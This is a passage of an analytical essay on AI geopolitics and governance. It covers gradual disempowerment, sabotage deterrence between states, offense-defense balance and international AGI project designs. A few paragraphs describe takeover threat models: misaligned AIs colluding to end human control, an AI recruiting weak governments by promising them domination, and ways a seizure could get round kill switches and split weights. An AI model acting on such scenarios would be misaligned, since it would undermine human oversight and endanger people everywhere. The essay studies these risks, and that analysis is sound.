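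Hanson's ems are copies of whole human minds, so they keep human feelings. Bostrom worries more about a stage that might follow Hanson's world, when engineers can take minds apart and recombine the pieces. Hanson's reassurance also does not cover AI systems that were never human. People could copy these just as easily, but we don't know whether they would enjoy anything.

### Failure without a takeover

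The AI researcher Andrew Critch has described how competition between companies could lead to human extinction, even if no single system seized power. In the main story of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), companies start using AI to advise their managers. It works so well that AI soon takes over the managers' jobs, and companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, because they can make deals faster than companies run by humans. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs no outside input and has replaced nearly all workers with robots and software.

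At first people benefit from cheap goods, so regulators find it hard to show that anyone is being harmed. Board members are no longer sure whether the companies serve people or merely keep them happy. By the time everyone agrees there is a problem, the companies are too well defended and too essential to shut down. Production then uses up things that humans need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

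Critch varies the details of the story. Engineers might lose their jobs before managers do, or banks might automate instead of being bypassed. The outcome is the same because competition pushes in the same direction whoever takes each step. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even though different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will usually catch up. Shutting down one company or fixing one AI might therefore achieve little. Critch recommends making individual systems care about people, but also reducing competitive pressure and finding ways for companies to cooperate.

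The companies could turn against humanity even if their AI were aligned, because the owners might give away control a little at a time. An aligned AI manager would presumably warn the owners that they were running out of oxygen. But a board that reviewed every decision would slow its company down, so it might tell the AI to check in less often, while wishing that the other boards would stop doing the same. The AI would be following instructions, but the owners would have less influence over what it did.

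This explanation works better for the early part of the story than for the end. Everyone would gain from an agreement not to destroy the atmosphere, and capable AI managers should be good at negotiating one. Extinction seems much more likely if the AI systems are also at least somewhat misaligned, or if something prevents their owners from making deals. Better alignment would therefore help substantially, even if the pressure to automate remained.

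### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to society as a whole. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on people. If AI ends that dependence, all three could drift away from what people want, even without a takeover or a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of output goes to labour. Companies therefore have to attract both customers and workers. If AI did the work, wages would no longer give most people influence over what the economy produces. They might still become richer through investments or benefits while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and many people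 could no longer afford necessities.

Culture depends on people to spread ideas, so an idea that ruins a community tends to disappear along with it. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, ideas could spread because they suit AI, even if they harm humans. A mostly harmless early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Conversations that users shared online became part of the training data for later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the same personality with a little prompting.

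AI could make the state less dependent on taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and revenue from AI companies might have a similar effect. Rulers could exploit this independence deliberately, but citizens could also lose influence without anyone intending it. Officials might rely on AI for more and more advice and administration because it worked well, until elections made little difference to what the government did.

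These changes could reinforce each other. Suppose companies replace most of their workers with AI. Households lose income, and strikes become less effective. Companies have more money for lobbying and advertising, which they use to weaken restrictions on AI and make it more popular. The government depends more on taxes from these companies, so it has less reason to resist them. People who get their news, advice and companionship from AI may find it harder to organise, or may not want to. Weaker rules and more favourable attitudes then lead to more automation.

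Attempts to fix one problem can make another worse. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If it regulates AI-generated culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they read and believe. Giving voters more direct control over the state would help with both problems, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to anyone or anything that influenced the voters.

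The argument rests on plausible mechanisms and historical comparisons, so it doesn't show how strong these links are. Pensioners in rich democracies, for instance, receive a large share of public spending although few of them work, because they vote and because most workers expect to retire. We don't know whether votes alone would protect people as well if almost nobody worked. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking indicators such as AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation.

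### Would people be able to resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or dislike what is happening might organise against it, and the resulting conflict could slow AI down or change its course. They might also react early, since merely expecting very powerful AI could cause upheaval, just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to. Some people are already mobilising in this way. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter in favour of developing the tools to slow down frontier AI.

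This is a good reason to expect people to resist, but it does not show that they would win. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance and expect competitive pressure to wear it down. Timing matters because a general strike is a serious threat only while employers need workers.

Ownership might protect people for longer. If wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, and everyone could own some capital through pensions or a public fund. If the economy grew a thousandfold, maintaining everyone's present standard of living would take only 0.1 percent of output. Spending so little would hardly put a company or country at a disadvantage, so competition alone would not force them to let people starve.

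Bostrom doubts that property rights would always hold against much more capable agents, who might steal from people or get governments to change the law in their favour. Kulveit and colleagues mention Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy was in a very strong position when the industrial revolution began, but it still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats remained rich for generations, though, which suggests that ownership may protect people's comfort better than their influence.

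Governments could protect human influence more directly through laws that require human oversight of important decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to support work by humans. Kulveit and colleagues favour such measures but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule prevents, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and countries that limit AI might fall behind those that don't. Falling behind is less of a concern for rules that have little effect on the economy. Requiring a human judge in criminal trials, for example, would probably not decide which country had the strongest economy.

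Expensive rules would need international agreement, and aligned AI might make that easier. It could represent people in negotiations too fast or complicated for them to follow, look for deals that leave everyone better off, and check whether others are keeping their promises. AI systems that could inspect each other's code might make commitments that humans cannot, such as a promise to slow down if and only if the other side does. Such checks and commitments would address the slow detection and lack of trust that keep firms racing in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

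Such help depends on whether people can trust the AI that represents them, and whether companies and governments let it negotiate about slowing down when it could be helping them compete. An agreement would also have to come early, because workers, voters and consumers can press for one most effectively while companies and governments still need them.

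## Can a balance among AI powers keep the peace?

The fear of losing a war gives competing states another reason to automate quickly and take risks with AI. Since the 1960s, political scientists have argued about how many great powers make war least likely, and their answers depend largely on how well states can judge each other's strength. AI could make such judgements much harder.

### Which number of powers is most peaceful?

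Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued that several powers are safer than two. Two powers form one pair, but five form ten. A country that quarrels with another about trade may need its support on something else, which gives it a reason to hold back. More powers also divide each country's attention. A country with four rivals can give each only a quarter of its attention on average, and Deutsch and Singer assumed that a dispute needs a minimum of attention to escalate into war. They did not expect a system of several powers to last forever, but they thought two tight blocs would be less stable in both the short and long run.

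In *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, Waltz (1964) defended the two-power world of the Cold War. Each superpower cared about events everywhere, so neither could expand anywhere unopposed. Waltz saw the frequent crises as useful because each side resisted early instead of waiting until only a major war could stop the other. Both superpowers were also so strong that either could lose an ally without much change in the balance between them.

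Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that a world with a single great power is more peaceful still. If one state is far ahead, no other can hope to win a contest for leadership, so none tries. The other major states also compete less with each other, because the leader can decide the outcome of their disputes.

Monteiro agreed that a sole great power has no equal to fight, but argued that it will probably fight weaker states. Those that resist it cannot turn to another great power for protection, so they arm themselves, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and the sole great power may attack before they succeed. If it withdraws from a region instead, the states there are freer to fight each other. The United States was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. Those 22 years make up less than a tenth of its history but include more than a quarter of its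 time at war.

Wohlforth and Monteiro disagree less than it seems, since Wohlforth was mainly concerned with wars between major powers. The historical record cannot settle the wider argument, because modern history contains only one period with two great powers and one with a single great power. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but nuclear weapons arrived just as their rivalry began, so we can't tell how much of the peace came from having only two powers. Systems with several great powers produced long peaceful periods in nineteenth-century Europe, but also both world wars.

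### How AI could upset the balance

Segal describes the present distribution of AI power as bipolar, although countries such as India, Japan and the Gulf States hope to change this by gaining an edge in energy, chips or some other part of the supply chain. If Waltz was right, a world with two AI powers should be fairly safe. However, each of Waltz's two powers knew roughly how strong the other was, and AI capabilities are hard to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that two governments could look at the same AI systems, draw opposite conclusions about who was ahead, and go to war with both expecting to win. One of them might not know that the other had hacked its systems.

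AI might also weaken the mechanism Deutsch and Singer relied on. A government with a million AI analysts could watch all its rivals closely at once, so having more rivals would no longer reduce the attention it could give each one. This might help it understand them better, but it would remove one of the reasons to expect that having more powers makes peace more likely.

A bigger problem is how quickly the balance could shift. Waltz's superpowers could lose an ally without serious harm, but neither could ignore a rival's intelligence explosion. States have sometimes started preventive wars because they expected to be weaker later. Wohlforth's argument does not address this danger, because it applies once one power is already far ahead. American dominance followed a Soviet collapse that did not require a war, whereas rivals might see AI dominance coming and try to stop it.

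Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the two leading countries would go to war over superintelligence. Leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's AI programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it saw an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's laboratories. Conflict over Taiwan is another danger, because China claims the island, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

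### Do nuclear weapons still deter?

Experts in the Perry World House collection, published with RAND, disagree about how dangerous this situation is. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability that has kept nuclear powers from attacking each other. To disarm a nuclear rival, a country would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons at once, without ever having rehearsed the attack in the real world. The rival could use decoys, move its launchers at random or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a country with a vastly larger economy and better conventional forces could not safely invade. Fearon worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

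Karl Mueller of RAND adds that leaders act on what they believe. A disarming strike might be impossible, but a government that thought its rival would soon be able to launch one could still attack first. The protection Fearon describes therefore depends on governments accepting his argument, and secret AI programmes will make that harder.

Sarah Kreps, another political scientist in the collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how capable anyone's AI is. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore suggests that reaching AGI faster could be safer, as long as governments can see enough of each other's progress from published tests and the amount of computing power in use. AGI could then help prevent wars by simulating, for example, how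 a rival would interpret a blockade or what sanctions would do to its economy.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, sees the speed of AI as dangerous in itself. Automated forces could start a "flash war" by reacting to each other before people understood what was happening, as trading programs caused a stock market crash within minutes in 2010. The superpowers had many years to develop hotlines, doctrines and habits of restraint, but AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months.

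Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress in 2026 looks closer to Brundage's forecast. Faster progress shortens the period of uncertainty that worries Kreps, but her argument also requires openness, which competition discourages. Anthropic's decision to redact much of METR's evidence about the company's research speed shows that a company can have good commercial reasons to hide what other governments would want to know.

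A simple formula shows why nuclear deterrence may not carry over to a race for AGI. Suppose an attacker loses I by launching a first strike, gains V if it succeeds, and suffers a further loss of D from retaliation if it fails. If the probability of success is π, striking is worthwhile only when πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0, so V must exceed [I + (1 − π)D]/π. With I = 10 and D = 1,000, V must exceed about 122 if the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, but 9,100 if it has a 10 percent chance. Weapons that can survive an attack lower π and therefore make striking first very unattractive.

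*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models an AGI race in which the disaster is an unsafe AI that harms everyone, regardless of who deploys it. A country that waits doesn't make itself any safer, because its rival can go ahead. The loss, D, is the same whether the country waits or deploys, so even an enormous potential disaster doesn't make either side more patient. Fear can restrain a country only if its own decision to race brings some loss that it could avoid by waiting.

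### Peace through threats of sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a way to deter states from racing to superintelligence. They expect a state to sabotage any rival AI project that might soon dominate it or escape human control. The state could secretly degrade the training of a model, launch cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb data centres. If every state expects this, none should gain by racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power is deterred from attacking because the other could retaliate. Under MAIM, a state would act before its rival finished the project, rather than after an attack.

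The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes between predicting that states will deter each other's superintelligence projects and recommending that they do. The prediction requires that superintelligence could disempower other countries, that China would sabotage an American project to prevent this, and that the United States would then back down. If each step had a 70 percent chance given the previous ones, the prediction would have only a 34 percent chance of being right. The recommendation could still make sense if states could make the weaker steps more likely.

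The threat works only if a state can see what its rival is doing. Today's largest data centres are hard to hide, but Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that developers might put them underground or spread training over many sites. Seeing a data centre also reveals little about how capable its AI is. Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that threats of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI, where Barnett and Scher work, calls this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that governments can start with spying and add formal verification later.

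AI projects must also stay vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think they are vulnerable because data centres are large and give off too much heat to bury easily, laboratories have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they could restore one saved before an attack. Even the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay, had also taken part in war games in which the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects without stopping them.

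The threat of a delay may not deter a country that expects to gain world dominance. Suppose success is worth G, sabotage succeeds with probability s, and the country loses C if its project is sabotaged. Racing is worthwhile if (1 − s)G is greater than sC. With G = 100 and C = 10, sabotage must succeed more than about 91 percent of the time to deter the country. If the response also includes attacks on other targets that raise C to 100, a success rate just above 50 percent is enough. MIRI therefore expects deterrence would come to depend on punishing the whole country, which is much more likely to start a war.

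Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. It could make the riskiest methods less attractive and force the rival to spend money on protection instead of research. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only missile attacks would remain as a threat.

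Under MAIM, states should therefore not protect their AI projects too well. This conflicts with advice to secure powerful models against theft. Brundage wants the world's five to ten most capable projects to meet high security standards, so that terrorists and reckless governments can't steal their models. Some measures might stop criminals without stopping a superpower, but a laboratory that China could easily sabotage would probably also be easier for others to break into.

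The threat must also be credible. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, especially if it was unsure that sabotage would work. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once governments understand what is at stake. They argue that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. They also say that a saboteur does not have to be identifiable, since developers will fear sabotage whoever is behind it. Developers will fear the damage either way, but the plan also uses small attacks to warn a rival before larger ones, and a warning works poorly if the rival doesn't know who sent it.

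Finally, states need some idea of where the threshold is. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest setting it at fully automated AI research by a huge fleet of AIs. MIRI objects that a developer could approach this point gradually, without obviously crossing a line, and that superintelligence might follow too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that this last step would take months to years, and argue that vague thresholds can still deter. For example, it is unclear how severe a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken the grid down. But an attack on a power grid is at least a clear event, whereas AI already speeds up research at the leading laboratories, and a rival might see its growing role there as ordinary business until very late.

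MIRI would move the threshold much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which are easier to monitor. This would be a better threshold for deterrence, but it would delay many of AI's benefits. States would then struggle to claim that they were only preventing bids for world domination.

Great powers seem quite likely to spy on each other's AI projects and sabotage them somewhat. The stronger prediction, that this will keep both sides from building superintelligence, requires sabotage to be very effective without leading to war, and the critics have good reasons to doubt that.

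### Protection instead of threats

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Peace depended on each side's ability to survive an attack and retaliate, and a constant threat to attack first would have undermined it. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other closely, avoid falling far behind, and make its data centres and infrastructure hard to disable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly recommend that the United States prepare to withstand whatever advanced AI brings, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

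Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields. In that case, no country would gain a sudden, overwhelming advantage, so promises and protection could be enough. But if one country might leap ahead in a few months, protecting its laboratories would make it harder for others to stop it, and they might attack before the protection was complete. The choice between Mazarr's plan and MAIM depends a lot on how fast takeoff is. Governments have to choose before they know how fast it will be, and building for one plan makes the other harder to adopt.

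### When cooperation becomes rational

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the choices of the United States and China. In the simplest game, each country decides once whether to cooperate with the other or sabotage it. Their economies grow fastest if both cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other cooperates. So both sabotage, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

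The following made-up payoffs have the same structure, with the American payoff first:

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **The US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **The US sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each intensifies competition. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, since players who meet again can usually reward cooperation and punish betrayal. Presumably the chance to do so helps less when one breakthrough could leave the loser unable to punish anyone.

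Cooperation may become possible once Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous systems. In the made-up example, suppose each country that sabotages creates a danger that lowers both countries' payoffs by r. If China cooperates, the United States gets 3 by cooperating and 4 − r by sabotaging. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 − r by cooperating and 2 − 2r by sabotaging. If r is greater than 1, each country does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

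Whether a government has a reason to cooperate depends on how large it believes the danger is. If Washington thinks r is 2 and Beijing thinks it is 0.5, only Washington has a reason to cooperate. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes an even less promising case, in which both sides think catastrophe is very unlikely and value winning more than they fear losing. Both would then rather race than pause together, so there is no agreement that both want. Shared evidence of danger could therefore do more for peace than a better-designed treaty, at least while governments disagree about the risk.

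### The case for many AIs

The powers discussed so far have been states, but some people would spread AI much more widely, so that no state or company could use it to dominate everyone else. Naam argues that the burden of proof is on those who want to concentrate AI for safety, because concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. The point about tyranny is fair, but the absence of past disasters is weak evidence about a new technology. A reader of Naam's essay also objected that variety is not always good, since nobody would feel safer in a world with many kinds of nuclear and biological weapons.

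Wide access brings some security benefits. Many users find faults that a developer's own testers miss. Systems made of separate parts can also contain the damage when one part fails. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, gives each program access only to what it needs, so someone who breaks into one program doesn't control the rest. Autonomous vehicles that used it withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. People could similarly build AI as a collection of specialised tools with limited permissions instead of one system that can do everything.

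Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people should deliberately speed up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools that help people spot false information. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains made it easier to defend and helped it keep a decentralised government. Easy defence lets small communities stay free without a powerful protector. They need one where attack is easy, and the protector may become a danger itself.

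### Can defence keep up with attack?

Whether broad access is safe depends on how AI affects the balance between attack and defence, and the answer may change as AI improves. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that growing investment on both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same independent chance of finding any one of them. Attackers can use the flaws they find and defenders miss.

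| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws that only attackers find |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Better AI makes the program less secure until each side finds half the flaws, and more secure after that. If defenders get the AI first, they can fix many flaws before attackers find them, which is a reason to give defenders access before releasing the model widely. The example assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find, but attackers need only one way in, and many hospitals and small companies install updates late.

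Defence is harder in biology than in software. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop, test and distribute. Air filters and good masks could help because they work against many diseases, including new ones, but people would have to install or stockpile them in advance.

The balance between attack and defence will probably vary in war too. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) identify several contests that AI could reshape, including hiding against finding and cyber offence against cyber defence. Better detection would help an army locate enemy troops, but it could also threaten the hidden submarines that keep nuclear deterrence stable. We would therefore learn little from a single verdict that AI favours attack or defence. The safety of broad access to AI depends mainly on whether a small group could carry out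 even one kind of attack that nobody could stop. Defence would have to hold in every field, because a single failure in biology could outweigh success in all the others.

### Would rival AIs check each other?

Defenders would increasingly rely on AI, so broad distribution also requires that the defenders' systems don't fail at the same time as the attackers'. The earlier example of three systems, each 80 percent likely to be aligned, gave only about a 1 percent chance that all were misaligned because it assumed independent failures. But developers use similar methods and data, and some train their models on the outputs of other developers' models. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a flaw that affects all three systems, and the remaining failures are independent. Each system is still 80 percent likely to be aligned, but the chance that all three are misaligned rises to about 10 percent.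 Adding more systems of the same kind would hardly reduce that chance.

The systems might also collude. Two misaligned AIs with different goals could both gain by ending human control and dividing resources between them, much as rival states have sometimes partitioned a weaker neighbour. Collusion would be less likely if the AIs had unrelated designs, and if they came into conflict, people might be able to change the outcome by siding with the safer one.

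That would require people to know which AI was safer and still have something useful to offer it. A misaligned AI could also make offers to people. Rendall and colleagues cite a scenario in which such an AI sends copies of itself to weak governments and promises them world domination in return for their help. If there were many competing governments, it would have more of them to approach.

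## Can control of AI be centralised without giving it to one country?

Countries that do not want to rely on rival AIs to check each other have two ways to control AI together. They could build AGI in a joint project that several governments own and direct, or keep separate projects and put them all under the same rules. In 1946 the United States proposed a plan for nuclear technology that combined joint ownership with common rules.

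### The Baruch Plan

In 1944, scientists and officials began looking for a way to prevent a nuclear arms race while sharing the benefits of atomic energy, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). An American report of March 1946, mostly the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own all the material needed for bombs. The report described inspections as a poor method of control, according to a short history from Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant.

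That June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the new authority would control every activity dangerous to world security. Baruch added penalties for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council.

Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* points out that the Soviets would have received in return only a promise that the Americans would eventually give them up. The talks dragged on until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is much weaker and relies on inspections, the method the 1946 report had rejected.

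The plan required the weaker side to accept controls first, when it was only three years from having its own weapon. A country close behind the leader in AI would have similar reasons to refuse. An agreement might be easier before anyone has AGI, because nobody would have to give up an existing advantage.

### Five models for an AGI project

Proposals for AGI mostly borrow from a few models. Some follow the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Others follow CERN, the physics laboratory run jointly by European governments, or Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Another model is a project led by the United Nations, which would include every country. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) instead proposes leaving AGI to companies and letting people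 and governments worldwide buy shares.

| Model | Who owns it | Who decides | Who benefits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **National project (Manhattan)** | One government | That government | Its own country, and others if it chooses | One country, or a few people within it, could dominate everyone else |
| **CERN for AGI** | Member governments | Member governments jointly | Members, and others if they share the results | Secrets are hard to keep, and the project may be too slow |
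| **Intelsat for AGI** | Governments and private investors | Governments, with votes weighted by investment | Investors, plus outside countries that follow the rules | The strongest member has most of the power and might seize the rest |
| **UN-led project** | All countries | All countries, perhaps with vetoes for some | Everyone, in principle | Powerful countries are unlikely to agree to it |
| **Open Global Investment** | Shareholders worldwide | Shareholders and directors, under the host government's laws | Shareholders, and governments that tax the profits | Influence depends on wealth, and the host might seize the company |

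Even a fully democratic national project in the United States would exclude about 96 percent of humanity. A national project might also be undemocratic, because secrecy can keep even senior politicians from knowing about it. Bostrom notes that Harry Truman, then vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project until after Roosevelt's death. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model. This would protect Americans better but give other countries no say.

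CERN can employ physicists from many countries because few people would want to steal its results. An AGI laboratory would have to protect its models from spies while employing staff from all its member countries. A UN-led project would have the same problem with nearly 200 countries, and disputes in the Security Council could paralyse it. But it would probably be the most legitimate of the five options and the most likely to include China.

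None of these models would prevent competition by itself. The Soviet Union set up a rival to Intelsat, Intersputnik, although it remained small. A joint project could have a monopoly on AGI only if governments also agreed to stop other projects, which would be at least as hard as agreeing on who owns the joint one.

### What the original Intelsat did

The United States could have built a satellite network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US chose a joint network partly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. The US also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that would mainly have served rich countries.

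Governments signed an interim agreement in 1964, two years after the American law that started the process. They were able to do so because they negotiated in a small group, without the UN or developing countries, and left the permanent terms for later. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5 percent. For important decisions, it also needed support from other members with 12.5 percent of the votes, which had to include at least some Europeans. On certain matters, including budgets and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

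Intelsat's network covered the whole globe by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. In 1973 a permanent agreement capped the American share at 40 percent. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share control of a valuable technology. But everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the other members could count on a better deal later. A lead in AGI might grow instead. Satellites also mattered less to the military than AGI would, and armed forces could build separate systems for their secret communications.

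### Who could decide what in an "Intelsat for AGI"?

The philosopher William MacAskill adapted this model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of chips. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join as an ordinary member.

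Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to train them. It would also pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. This would bring AGI sooner, but Forethought accepts this because a large lead would let the project pause for a few months at dangerous moments. If China stayed outside and kept up, the project would have sped up the race without gaining the time to pause.

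The project's equity would go to four groups:

- 52 percent to the United States;
- 15 percent to the other eight founders together;
- 10 percent to countries in good standing, meaning those that neither train frontier models without permission nor attack members;
- 23 percent for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. Companies and individuals would receive profits but have no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Major decisions would include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on its goals, when to deploy a model or publish its weights, and whether to amend the treaty.

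| | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Can the US pass it alone?** | Yes, with 52% of the votes | No, it needs at least five other founders |
| **Can the US block it?** | Yes, the others have at most 48% | Yes, the others cannot reach two-thirds |
| **Can the other founders block it?** | No | Yes, if any four refuse |

The rule about founders matters because the United States could have two-thirds of the votes by itself. Company shares carry no vote, so if companies bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or about 68 percent. If the shares for countries in good standing carried no votes either, it would have 78 percent. By comparison, if all the equity carried votes, the nine founders together would have 67 percent, barely enough to pass a major decision without anyone else.

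In that case, only the requirement that five other founders agree would stop the United States from making major decisions alone. MacAskill's draft treaty includes the two-thirds vote but not this requirement. A real treaty would need to include it, or fix the American vote at 52 percent however many shares companies bought.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that giving other countries influence over only a few major decisions would provide most of the benefits of international control, while still letting the United States run the project quickly from day to day. This works only if the remaining decisions are routine. The major decisions don't include budgets or research priorities, which could determine which capabilities the AI develops first.

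The draft treaty is temporary. Members would agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In an intelligence explosion, five years could bring decades' worth of technological change. The United States could block any new terms that reduced its share, so the promise to renegotiate would protect the other members much less if they had lost their bargaining power by then.

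### Could one member seize the project?

Voting rules would mean little if the United States could take over the project once it had AGI. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, and the main contractor would probably be an American company. Forethought would therefore put the other half in other founding countries. It would also give all the founders access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically feasible, it would divide the encrypted model weights among the founders so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

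Dividing the weights protects a stored copy, but a model has to be unlocked to run. A government that controlled the building where the model runs might be able to copy the weights during use, unless the chips prevented this. It could then run the copy on chips outside the project, and American companies own most of the world's AI chips.

The same rule would let any six of the eight allies unlock the weights without the United States. If Washington seized the data centres on its territory, the allies could still run the model on theirs. This should help deter a seizure, but it might also make Washington reluctant to join, since six allies could take the model for themselves.

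The value of the kill switches depends on how many countries must act together to use them. If any founder could stop the project alone, New Zealand could demand concessions by threatening to shut it down. Bostrom suggests a system in which data centres keep running only while they receive signed messages from at least N of M countries. If the eight allies hold keys and N is 3, the data centres stop once six of them withhold their messages. A government could not get round this by cutting the cables, because that would block the messages too. It might manage to replace the locks or the hardware, but that would take time.

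Safeguards of this kind would delay a seizure more than they would prevent it. A delay of three months might be enough for the allies to cut off supplies, restart the model on their own territory or threaten retaliation. In a very fast takeoff, though, three months might also be long enough for a government with a stolen copy to become too powerful to stop. The draft treaty also requires that the AI not be loyal to any single country or person. Such an AI might refuse to help with a seizure, but whoever had the weights could try to retrain it.

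The safeguards would protect the founders from each other, but would not protect outside countries if the founders agreed to use the AI against them.

### Why not include every country?

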